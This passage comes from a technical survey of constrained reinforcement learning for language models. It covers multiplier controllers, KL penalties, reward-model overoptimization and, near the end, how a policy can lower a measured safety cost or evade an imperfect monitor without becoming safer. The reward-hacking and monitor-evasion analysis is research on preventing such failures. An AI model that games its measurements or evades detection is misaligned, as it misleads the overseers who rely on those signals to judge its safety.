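A language model feels λ and β at once, and neither has a fixed meaning without the other. If the policy could take any form, the best one for a given pair of weights would be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((R(y) − λC(y))/β)

The reward therefore has weight 1/β and the cost has weight λ/β. Wachi and colleagues use this to train in two stages. They first train for reward alone with KL coefficient β, then take the result as the new reference model and train for safety alone with coefficient β/λ. In theory, this gives the same final policy as training for both at once, and the stages can go in either order, but the designer still has to choose λ.

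Chittepu and colleagues calculate that a small increase in λ lowers the average cost at a rate of Var(C)/β, where Var(C) is the variance of the cost score among the policy's responses to a prompt. As an invented example, suppose the reference model's reward and cost scores follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations of 1 for reward and 2 for cost and a correlation of 0.5. The average cost is 0 and the cost limit is −3.

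| β | λ that meets the limit | Fall in cost per unit of λ | Highest stable K_I | KL divergence at that λ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 40 | 0.05 | 39 |

The fourth column assumes the plain multiplier update and a policy that adapts fully between updates. Cutting β to a tenth makes the cost ten times as responsive to λ, so a gain that previously kept the loop stable can make it unstable. An adaptive KL controller, which lowers β early in every run, would change this responsiveness while the λ loop is operating.

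Safe RLHF keeps β at 0.1 but couples the two weights in another way. It attaches half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, and then divides the objective by 1 + λ. Collecting the terms gives

(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) KL

The KL term keeps a constant weight of 0.05 while the reward's weight falls as λ rises, so the KL coefficient relative to the reward grows from 0.05 at λ = 0 to 0.5 at λ = 9. A rising λ therefore also strengthens the pull toward the reference model. In the first round that model was Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to half of the evaluation prompts. In later rounds it was the previous round's safer policy, so the same pull reduced safety less, but the policy could drift further over three rounds than any single round allowed.

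The formula for the best policy can also be used to find λ before any training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain how Huang, Li and colleagues did this in 2024 with one-shot dualization. Substituting the formula into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, which an algorithm can minimize over λ without updating the policy. The policy then needs only one training run with that λ.

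Chittepu and colleagues use the same idea without training the policy. They sample several responses per prompt from the unchanged model, score them, and find the λ at which the reweighted average cost equals the limit. They can use binary search because the cost can only fall as λ rises. For each new prompt, the system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest R − λC. This method performed best among the decoding methods they tested and came close to methods that fine-tune the model.

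Both approaches avoid oscillation because they have no feedback loop, but they also lose the correction that feedback provides. Li and colleagues object that a neural network may never reach the ideal policy that the calculation assumes. The calculation also requires a sample with enough relevant responses. Reweighting 100 samples can represent a divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than enough for the first row of the table but far too little for the second. A calibrated λ is most trustworthy when the safe policy is close to the reference model. Chittepu and colleagues warn that even then it may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

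### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit and colleagues reject the adjusted multiplier because its standard guarantees apply to an average of the policies seen in training, and averaging a large model's parameters does not produce that average. The objection holds for those guarantees, but not for last-iterate results on regularized problems, such as training with a KL penalty, because those results concern the final policy.

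Their alternative, CS-RLHF, keeps λ constant and maximizes

J − λ max(0, J_C − d)

where J is the average reward score. When a batch's average cost is over the limit, the cost gradient has weight λ, and otherwise it has weight zero. Pandit and colleagues prove that if no reward exceeds R_max in size, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever λ is at least R_max/ε. The proof uses the assumption that the best feasible policy has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be negative, as the theorem's statement allows, λ has to be twice as large. In the experiments λ was 20. For rewards between −10 and 10, the corrected bound then permits an excess of 1, which is the entire range of their cost score.

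A more useful result from the general theory of such penalties is that, when there is no duality gap, any λ above the right multiplier λ* makes the solution exactly feasible. But nobody knows λ* beforehand. In the earlier worked example, where λ* was 3.5 and the cost limit was 25, a fixed λ of 3 would leave the cost at 30. With a fixed λ of 20, the penalty would be either fully on or off. It would be on in about one iteration in six and would lower the cost by 16.5 each time. This avoids windup because no sum is stored, but the cost still swings around the limit.

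Pandit and colleagues' tests show that the choice of λ matters. At λ = 30, every response was in the safe region, but many had low reward scores, and the policy suppressed answers that would have been both safe and useful. With λ varying between 3 and 10, about half of the unsafe responses to adversarial prompts remained unsafe. They chose λ = 20 after comparing several values, and acknowledge that the right value depends on the task. A fixed penalty therefore removes the need to tune the gain of the multiplier update, but λ must again be tuned.

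CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled responses, many of which contain alarming words but are harmless. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each of the four combinations and had people judge the models' responses to 200 adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
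|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Both changes helped, the new cost model more clearly. An independent safety classifier ranked the four policies in the same order. Dai and colleagues had found that a safety classifier worked poorly as a cost signal, so the choice of training examples probably matters more than the form of the loss.

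The fixed penalty's advantage is less certain because it rises from 10.5 to 20.5 percentage points with the new cost model. That model's scores run from 0 to 1, so they can exceed the limit by only a few tenths, whereas Safe RLHF's scores can exceed it by several units. If the adjusted runs kept Safe RLHF's α of 0.04, λ would take about 240 updates to rise from 1 to 20 at a steady excess of 0.1. In that case, the comparison may have been between a strong fixed penalty and an adjusted one that hardly had time to grow. Stooke and colleagues' gradient scaling leaves the same problem of units unsolved.

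Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop a related method in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. They keep λ between zero and a cap and update it several times for each policy update. If λ fully adapted each time, it would jump to the cap whenever the cost was over the limit and to zero whenever it was under, which is exactly the fixed penalty. Their convergence proof requires extra curvature in λ, which smooths this switch. The language-model test used Pythia-70m, a very small model, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

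### Optimistic updates on a language model

Li and colleagues keep the adjusted multiplier, λ, and try to make the final policy reliable. Their method first predicts the next policy and the next λ, then uses these predictions to update both. Their theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. If the policy can also take any form and the averages are exact, the policy's distance from the best policy and the error in λ both shrink by a constant factor per iteration.

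For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The proof also requires assumptions about how smoothly the policy depends on its parameters and how accurate each update is. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the minimum probability of a response. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. So even if the assumption holds, the bound may be too loose to predict anything about a real model.

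Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the Beaver reward and cost models. They trained the policy with PPO and updated the log of the multiplier, ln λ, with the optimistic gradient method, which has equal proportional and integral terms. The experiment therefore tests a damped multiplier more than the full method in the theorem. The damped version met the constraint with a competitive reward, while the undamped version ended with worse safety.

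Li and colleagues chose the settings to make the plain version unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF's first round, and the step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. The test therefore shows that a proportional term can stabilize a badly tuned language-model loop, but not that it helps at ordinary settings. The evaluation also used the same two models that supplied the training scores.

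### Budgets for length and refusals

Some constraints on language models need no learned cost. Training on mathematics problems tends to produce long chains of reasoning, and a program can count their tokens exactly. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a budget B for the average response length and gives a response of length L the cost (L − B)/B. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a response of 6,000 tokens has a cost of 2 and one of 500 has a cost of −0.75. Short responses therefore offset long ones, which would be dangerous if the cost measured harm but is the purpose of this constraint, since it lets hard problems use more than the budget if easy ones use less. According to the paper, weighting this linear cost by λ can make policy updates unstable.

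*Leash* (2025) uses a multiplier to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model toward a target length of 4,000 tokens. In its plots, average length falls and then levels off, while the method's two variants remain similarly accurate. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem by minimizing the length budget while keeping performance above a threshold, so the multiplier λ rises when answers get worse. This suits developers who know how accurate a model must be but not how many tokens that takes.

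The measurement problem arises again with refusals. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains models that read images as well as text, with one budget for harmful responses and another for refusals of harmless requests. Its training algorithm, GRPO, uses only relative scores, so it is unaffected if the scorer adds the same amount to every response's score. But the multiplier update compares the average score with the budget, so that average has to equal the true rate.

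An off-the-shelf scorer built from a model with 4 billion parameters overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. The refusal multiplier, λ, climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although judges found that the policy wrongly refused only 2 per cent of requests. The policy responded harmfully to 7.6 per cent of new prompts, barely better than the 8.9 per cent from GRPO without budgets. If the scorer's bias stays at 16 points, the measured refusal rate cannot fall below 16 per cent even when the policy never refuses. With any smaller refusal budget, λ would rise for as long as training continued, whatever the gains. The remedy is to calibrate the scorer's average against trusted labels before using the scorer in the loop.

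### Lessons from control, tested and untested

Language-model experiments confirm that the plain update can oscillate. *RedRFT* (2025) trains a model to write adversarial prompts while limiting how much gibberish they contain, and reports that a badly chosen learning rate for the multiplier caused severe oscillation and unstable training. This result and Li and colleagues' runs are direct evidence that the gain matters. Only Li and colleagues tested whether adding a proportional term fixes the problem, and they did so on one model at one deliberately poor setting.

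The case for using a derivative term, scaling the cost gradient to the reward gradient, and adapting the gains during training still comes from research on robots, as does the advice on starting values. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) found that when a policy trained on recorded data continues to learn by acting, a poor initial multiplier causes either many violations or little progress. The paper addresses this with a PID controller whose gains can vary between one-tenth and ten times their initial values.

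Fine-tuning a language model also starts from a trained policy, so the same mismatch is likely, and a short run leaves less time to correct it. But a language model can often refuse a harmful request from the start and only needs to do so more consistently, whereas a robot's policy must learn the task and the constraint together. The language model's cost may therefore respond to λ much faster, which would favour smaller gains than the robot experiments suggest.

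## When the policy exploits the reward

The controllers described so far regulate a cost or a divergence and take the reward as given. For a language model, the reward is often a reward model's score. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those the reward model overrates. Overoptimization begins when raising the score further makes the responses worse. The usual protection is to control the KL divergence from the reference model, and a less common one is to constrain the score itself.

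### Measuring overoptimization

Tracking the true result throughout a training run takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

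They optimized by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The curves that fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value, were

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still held. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. If the gold score peaks at 10 nats, the formula therefore implies that the policy is no better than the initial one at about 74 nats.

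Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

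Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty coefficient and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. A penalized run followed the same gold curve as an unpenalized one but stopped earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. On this evidence, a KL controller can set how far a run moves along the curve but can't raise the gold score at a given divergence. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's own limit on the size of each step seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but could not explain why.

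The best KL target also depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses and carries no information about the others. Even the best of 2M draws is expected to beat the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)), and a policy with a divergence of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

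√(min(log M, K))

and there is little point in letting K grow much beyond log M. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gold score.

These tests used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the responses, so the number of nats does not apply to PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimized.

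### A worked example with five responses

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has only five possible responses, and two faulty proxies score them.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
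| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare responses, d and e. Proxy B overrates a, the most common one. As in the earlier formula for the best policy, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β), where β is the KL coefficient. With proxy A, the results are:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
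|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.167 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 2.66 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

At first, probability moves from a to c, which really is better. Later it moves from c to d and e, whose combined share grows from 4 per cent in the reference model to 31 per cent at β = 0.167 and 80 per cent at β = 0.05. The proxy score rises throughout, so the peak would not be visible from the training log alone.

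Proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward under the reference model. The true reward still declined, because whether it rises or falls depends on the correlation under the current policy. As 1/β increases, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true reward across the current policy's responses. This covariance starts positive, reaches zero near β = 0.167 and then turns negative.

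### Does a controlled KL divergence prevent exploitation?

The argument for using KL control to guard against exploitation assumes that the reward model is reliable on responses like those of the reference model, and that the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from such responses. If both assumptions are true, keeping the divergence at a target limits the reward model's error.

Reward models are plausibly reliable near the reference model, since developers often train them on responses from similar models. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* by sorting the responses from a PPO run into two groups: those containing only tokens that were reasonably likely given the reward model's training data, and those containing at least one unlikely token. The proxy agreed with the gold model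 on 75.9 per cent of comparisons involving likely responses but only 58.1 per cent of those involving unlikely ones. Two further runs showed similar gaps, and the share of unlikely responses grew during training.

But a reward model can also be wrong about common responses. In Wahi's example, proxy B has a −0.43 correlation with the true reward under the reference model, so training on it lowers the true reward from the first step. A divergence of 0.06 nats lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.26, and 0.47 nats lowers it to 0.09. With proxy A, the true reward is still rising at 0.47 nats. With proxy B, an adaptive KL controller would lower the true reward, because it reduces β until the policy reaches the target divergence.

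KL is also an imperfect guide to the reward model's reliability. It measures distance from the reference model, while reliability depends on the reward model's training data and on what kind of response is becoming more likely. In an example from Wahi, three responses are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives one a score of 1. A policy 0.28 nats from the reference can avoid that response and have an average error of 0.15, while a policy only 0.013 nats away favours it and has an error of 0.40.

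Dai and colleagues found a similar mismatch in training. Their method, BSPO, predicts how likely each token is given the reward model's training data, and assigns a very low value to tokens below a threshold. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at divergences where it had already begun to fall in KL-penalized runs. GPT-4o also compared models from different stages of training, and the comparisons gave each model an Elo rating. Ordinary PPO's rating rose from 1,178 to 1,182 halfway through training, then fell to 1,164. BSPO's reached 1,225 and then 1,254. This is decent evidence that distance from the reward model's data matters more than distance from the reference model, although the judges were again models.

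Whether holding KL limits the error depends on how large the errors can be. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, Wahi notes that the average error can change by at most

M√(KL/2)

relative to the reference model. At 0.02 nats, the limit is a tenth of the range. At 2 nats it equals the whole range, which the change could not exceed anyway. A target such as the 8 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is therefore far beyond the point where this guarantee has any content, though the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

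If the error has no fixed range, its effect depends on the shape of its distribution. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the proxy score comes from the true reward. The true reward then never falls as the proxy rises, so the decline in true reward in their experiments must have had another cause.

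Heavy-tailed errors, which Kwa and colleagues studied in 2024, are far more dangerous. An error is heavy-tailed if very large values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above s is 1/s³. One response in a billion then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among these is 1,500. Suppose also that these responses are actually no better than the others. A policy that gives them 1 per cent of its probability and otherwise copies the reference model raises its average proxy score by 15, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, giving the same probability to the one response in a billion with the largest errors would raise the score by about 0.06.

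Choosing even rarer responses makes this worse. Among the one in 10¹⁵ responses with an error above 100,000, the average error is 150,000. Giving them 0.1 per cent of the probability raises the average score by 150 and adds only 0.03 nats of KL divergence. No KL target above zero limits the score that a policy could gain from such errors. An actual training run might never sample responses this rare, and the gain can't be unlimited if the reward model's scores are bounded.

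### Correlated proxies and a stricter distance

The reason KL fails here is that it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a very rare response a thousand times more common costs little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = the average of π(y)/π_ref(y), over responses y drawn from π, minus 1

In the first heavy-tailed policy, χ² is about 100,000 while KL is 0.15 nats. In Wahi's example with proxy A, lowering β from 0.167 to 0.05 multiplies KL by 2.3 and χ² by 8.

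*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on ORPO, a 2025 method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalizes the square root of the χ² divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. For robots and other multi-step tasks, ORPO compares how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action.

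Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Let z be the policy's gain in proxy score, in standard deviations under the reference policy. The true reward then improves by at least

r z − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − z²)

of its own standard deviations. With Wahi's proxy A and its actual correlation of 0.93, this guarantees a gain of 0.33 at β = 0.167, where the real gain is 0.36. At β = 0.05 it guarantees no gain. Among the coefficients in the table, the guarantee is highest at 0.167, which is also where the true reward is highest.

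Choosing r is difficult because it depends on the true reward, which the designer doesn't know. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result, ending with values from 0.3 to 0.9. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. Their five tasks included traffic control, blood-glucose management and the fine-tuning of a language model. Their policies had true rewards comparable to ORPO's and better worst-case rewards, which is unsurprising because the worst-case reward was their training objective.

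The guarantee also doesn't cover situations that the reference policy never visits, because a correlation under that policy doesn't restrict rewards there. Liu and colleagues left such cases out of their worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. In practice, the method depends on a second network that estimates the probability ratios. The original version of ORPO trained this network too little, and its policies entered regions that the reference policy had hardly covered. Training the network for longer reduced these visits.

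A KL divergence that stays at its target shows that the controller works and that the policy has moved by a known average amount. It also limits how much the average error can have grown, if errors are bounded and the target is well below 2 nats. A steady divergence is not evidence that the responses have improved. In Wahi's example, a controller could hold the divergence at 2.66 nats while the true reward stayed at 0.40, below the 0.67 available at a lower target. Finding the better target requires some measurement of the true reward.

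### Constraining the score itself

Such a measurement also lets developers find the score at which a reward model stops being useful and use that score as a constraint. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) does this for rewards that combine several reward models, each scoring a different aspect of quality. Developers usually add these components with fixed weights. But each component may fail at a different score, so stopping training before one fails may forgo improvements that another could still provide. The paper uses the term "proxy point" for the score past which a component stops helping.

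Moskovitz and colleagues used GPT-2 as the policy and trained it to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component of the reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched what the human speaker had said next. The other checked whether the line had the same intent as the human reply, such as informing or asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged six automatic measures, three of similarity to the human reply and three of variety. They chose these measures because training on either component would eventually lower them, and state that they were not trying to model human preferences.

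To locate the proxy points, they trained policies on one component at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked the evaluation score, which rose and then fell in both cases. They also fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both components. The surface peaked at a different point from the pair found separately, because the components are correlated and training on one also changes the other. The thresholds in the main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

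They then compared several ways of using the thresholds:

| Method | What training maximizes | Constraint on each component | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least its proxy point | Good, but intent kept rising past its point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Exactly its proxy point | Slightly better than μ-PPO at the end |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the components | At most its proxy point | Worse, with oscillations |

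The first two reverse the usual arrangement. The KL divergence becomes the quantity to minimize, and the scores become constraints. In ξ-PPO, each component has a stored multiplier ξ, which rises while the score is below its proxy point and falls while it is above. The weight in the objective is w = tanh(ξ), which always lies between −1 and 1. With two components, the policy maximizes

−(2 − w₁ − w₂) KL + w₁ × METEOR + w₂ × intent

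The weights can turn negative because each constraint is an equality. A weight of zero would only remove the incentive to raise a score, and training on the other component might still push that score past its proxy point. With w₁ = −0.2, training lowers the METEOR score.

Both methods that minimized KL beat PPO with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues gave each side similar resources, using ten initial runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable, as one would expect if fixed weights suit only one length of training.

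They also tested thresholds 10 per cent lower and 10 per cent higher. With the lower thresholds, the evaluation score improved faster but levelled off sooner. With the higher ones, the policy overoptimized the components and ended with a worse evaluation score. Thresholds from the fitted surface worked better than those found for each component alone. These tests are good evidence that the location of the thresholds matters and that a 10 per cent error is enough to worsen the results. But they used the same evaluation score to find the thresholds and to judge the results, so the experiments do not show that people would prefer the responses.

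Familiar control problems also appeared here. In one All-PPO run, the weights and scores swung widely. Moskovitz and colleagues kept the momentum in the multiplier update at 0.1 or below, because higher momentum left the weights high for too long after the policy had met a constraint. Sohrabi and colleagues later showed that positive momentum removes damping, which explains the delay.

### Searching for the thresholds in one run

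Ten runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the proxy points during a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which improves a set of candidate points without gradients. With two components, it keeps three pairs of thresholds. ξ-PPO trains the policy to reach each pair, and the evaluation score ranks the pairs. The method then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. It moves further in that direction if the result is good and pulls back if it is bad.

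The search ran for 256,000 training steps, twice as many as an ordinary run but a fifth of the 1.28 million in ten runs. It scored well in evaluation, though in one example it settled on a local maximum instead of the best pair. It helped to start from thresholds near the reference model's scores, because random pairs were often impossible to reach. It also helped to spend at most an eighth of the run on any one pair and to reuse earlier evaluations for pairs within 5 per cent of one already tried.

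Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the reachable region was small, so the initial pairs had a fair chance of including a reasonable one. The search would be harder with more components or a larger region. Each evaluation also uses a policy already trained under all the previous thresholds, which could matter if overoptimization is hard to reverse.

The search adds an outer feedback loop that uses the evaluation score as its measurement. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all versions of the method need a trusted evaluation, and they suggest pausing training occasionally to ask human judges. If the outer loop uses another proxy instead, repeated searching can overoptimize that proxy too.

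### The 2025 reimplementation

Dai and colleagues reimplemented ξ-PPO as a baseline for BSPO in a more realistic setup. The policy was Alpaca-7B, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and a single learned reward model of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters replaced the two automatic scores. They located the proxy point from several PPO runs and chose the most conservative value.

Dai and colleagues found that the tanh function made the multiplier respond too slowly. Their large batches left few training steps, and the weight stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint. Much of this delay comes from the published update, which differentiates through the tanh and so multiplies each step by its slope. At a weight of 0.96 the slope is 0.08, so the multiplier moves at 8 per cent of its normal speed, and at a weight of 0.995 it moves at 1 per cent. They therefore removed the tanh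 and clipped the multiplier itself between −1 and 1. A clipped multiplier starts to fall at full speed as soon as the error changes sign, which avoids the kind of delay that windup causes.

With clipping, the controller kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. BSPO reached a higher gold score with all three reward models. Dai and colleagues also describe the constrained method as the most unstable of those they tested, with response lengths that varied unpredictably. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to set a threshold for overoptimization.

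Wahi's example shows how the gold score can change while the proxy score stays the same. A policy that always gives response c has a score of 0.80 from proxy A and a true reward of 0.90. A policy that gives response d 87 per cent of the time and response a the rest of the time has the same proxy score but a true reward of 0.35. Many policies can have the same proxy score, and minimizing the KL divergence is supposed to determine which one training produces. With one reward model, the policy that reaches a given score with the least divergence is also the best policy for some fixed KL coefficient β, so a proxy point, a KL target and a fixed coefficient are three ways of choosing from the same set of policies. In the example, holding the proxy score at 0.79 gives the same policy as fixing β at 0.167.

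If Dai and colleagues' runs had settled at such a policy, the gold score would have settled too. Its movement suggests that the policy was still drifting among responses that the proxy scored the same, perhaps because of the unstable multiplier. The reimplementation therefore doesn't test the method's main attraction, balancing several reward models that fail at different scores. It does show that the controller's reading can stay steady while the true result changes, even when the threshold comes from a trusted evaluation of earlier runs.

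## When the policy exploits the cost measurement

In Dai and colleagues' reimplementation, a controller kept a reward model's score near its threshold while the quality of the responses kept changing. A controller can likewise hold the measured cost at the limit while the true cost, which the designers want to limit, stays well above it. The controller may even help create this gap, because it keeps raising λ until the measured cost falls, regardless of how the policy lowers it.

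### The argument and the objections to it

The controller's only input is the measured cost. This may be harmless in a simulator, where the program that moves the robot also keeps an exact count of its steps inside hazards. But an exact count can still measure the wrong thing. On the *Goal* task, a robot that crosses a hazard twice as fast spends half as many steps inside it and so halves its cost. If the hazard represents wet concrete, the fast crossing probably does as much damage as the slow one. For harm done by a language model, the controller has only a network's estimate, not an exact count.

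The argument also holds only if some behaviour lowers the measured cost without lowering the true cost. No such behaviour exists if the measurement is wrong by the same amount everywhere. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every response correctly, so selecting responses by it does no harm. A constant error in the cost can still do harm. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier update compares the cost with an absolute limit, so even a small error can move λ in the wrong direction.

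Exploits may also be too rare for training to find, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy has sampled. A response that the policy gives once in a million samples has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100,000 samples and a 63 per cent chance in a million. A rare exploit is easier to find when partial versions of it also lower the score, because training can then reach the full version in small steps.

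A further premise is that the constraint penalty favours whichever reduction in measured cost loses the least reward. But PPO follows the local gradient and does not compare all the options, so it may settle into real avoidance before it samples an exploit that loses less reward. A KL penalty also affects which behaviour the policy learns. It discourages exploits that are far from the reference model's responses, but it favours an exploit over safe behaviour when the exploit is closer to those responses.

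The last premise is that the controller stops tightening once the measured cost is within the limit. This follows from the update rules, because λ stops rising when the error is zero, whatever the true cost is.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a related argument about agents that gain reward for completing a task and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose an agent commits N violations, each gaining g, and the monitor detects a fraction p of them, with a penalty of λ per detection. The agent's net gain is N(g − λp). Reducing p by 0.01 is worth 0.01λN, so doubling λ doubles the reward for evading the monitor. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading detection. Baum analyzes only the incentives and does not establish how often agents learn to do this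 in training.

### Two ways to reach the limit

An invented example shows what the premises imply together. A policy trained for reward alone has a cost of 60, and the limit is 25. Real avoidance, such as driving around hazards, loses 0.4 units of return per unit of cost. Lowering only the measurement, such as by crossing hazards where a sensor works badly, loses 0.1. If the policy avoids a units of cost and the measurement misses m units, then

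measured cost = 60 − a − m

true cost = 60 − a

Lagrangian = constant + (λ − 0.4)a + (λ − 0.1)m

When λ is below 0.1, it is not worthwhile for the policy to avoid hazards or to lower the measured cost without avoiding them. Between 0.1 and 0.4, only lowering the measured cost is worthwhile. Above 0.4, both are worthwhile, but the policy still avoids a hazard only where it cannot lower the measured cost instead. The outcome depends on how much of the cost can go unmeasured.

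| Cost the measurement can miss | λ settles near | Measured cost | True cost | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 25 | 25 | 14 |
| Up to 20 units | 0.4 | 25 | 45 | 8 |
| Any amount | 0.1 | 25 | 60 | 3.5 |

(As in the two-action example, the policy needs some regularization or damping to settle at these values instead of cycling around them.)

A designer who watches λ and the measured cost cannot tell a true cost of 25 from a true cost of 45, because λ and the measured cost are the same in both cases. The return differs, but nobody knows beforehand what return a safe policy would achieve.

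A low, steady λ is no better as evidence that the policy avoids hazards. λ would also settle at 0.1 if a safe detour really lost only 0.1 units of return for each unit of cost it removed. λ reflects the return lost by whichever remaining way of lowering the measured cost loses the least return, and that may or may not involve avoiding hazards.

An exploit can look like progress in the training log. Suppose λ has settled at 0.4 with real avoidance, and the policy then learns an exploit that sacrifices less reward. The measured cost drops below the limit, so λ starts to fall. Once λ is below 0.4, real avoidance loses more reward than it saves in penalties, and the true cost climbs back toward 60. Meanwhile, the log shows a policy that meets the limit with a smaller penalty and a higher return.

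Faster control does not help, because the gains affect how quickly λ settles but not the value it settles at. If the measurement can miss any amount of cost, the true cost is 60 at every λ, because the policy always loses less return by lowering the measurement than by avoiding the hazard. The exploited run would also look better by the usual measure of total violation. With the plain update, K_I = 0.001 and λ starting at zero, the measured excesses must add up to 400 to bring λ to 0.4, but only to 100 to bring it to 0.1.

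Overshoot in λ could make exploitation more likely. If the policy has not yet learned any way to avoid hazards, each unit of cost that the measurement misses is worth λ − 0.1, which is 0.3 at λ = 0.4 and 4.9 at λ = 5. Damping the loop would limit this extra incentive but leave the resting point unchanged. This reasoning is based on the example, and the experiments below test only parts of it.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

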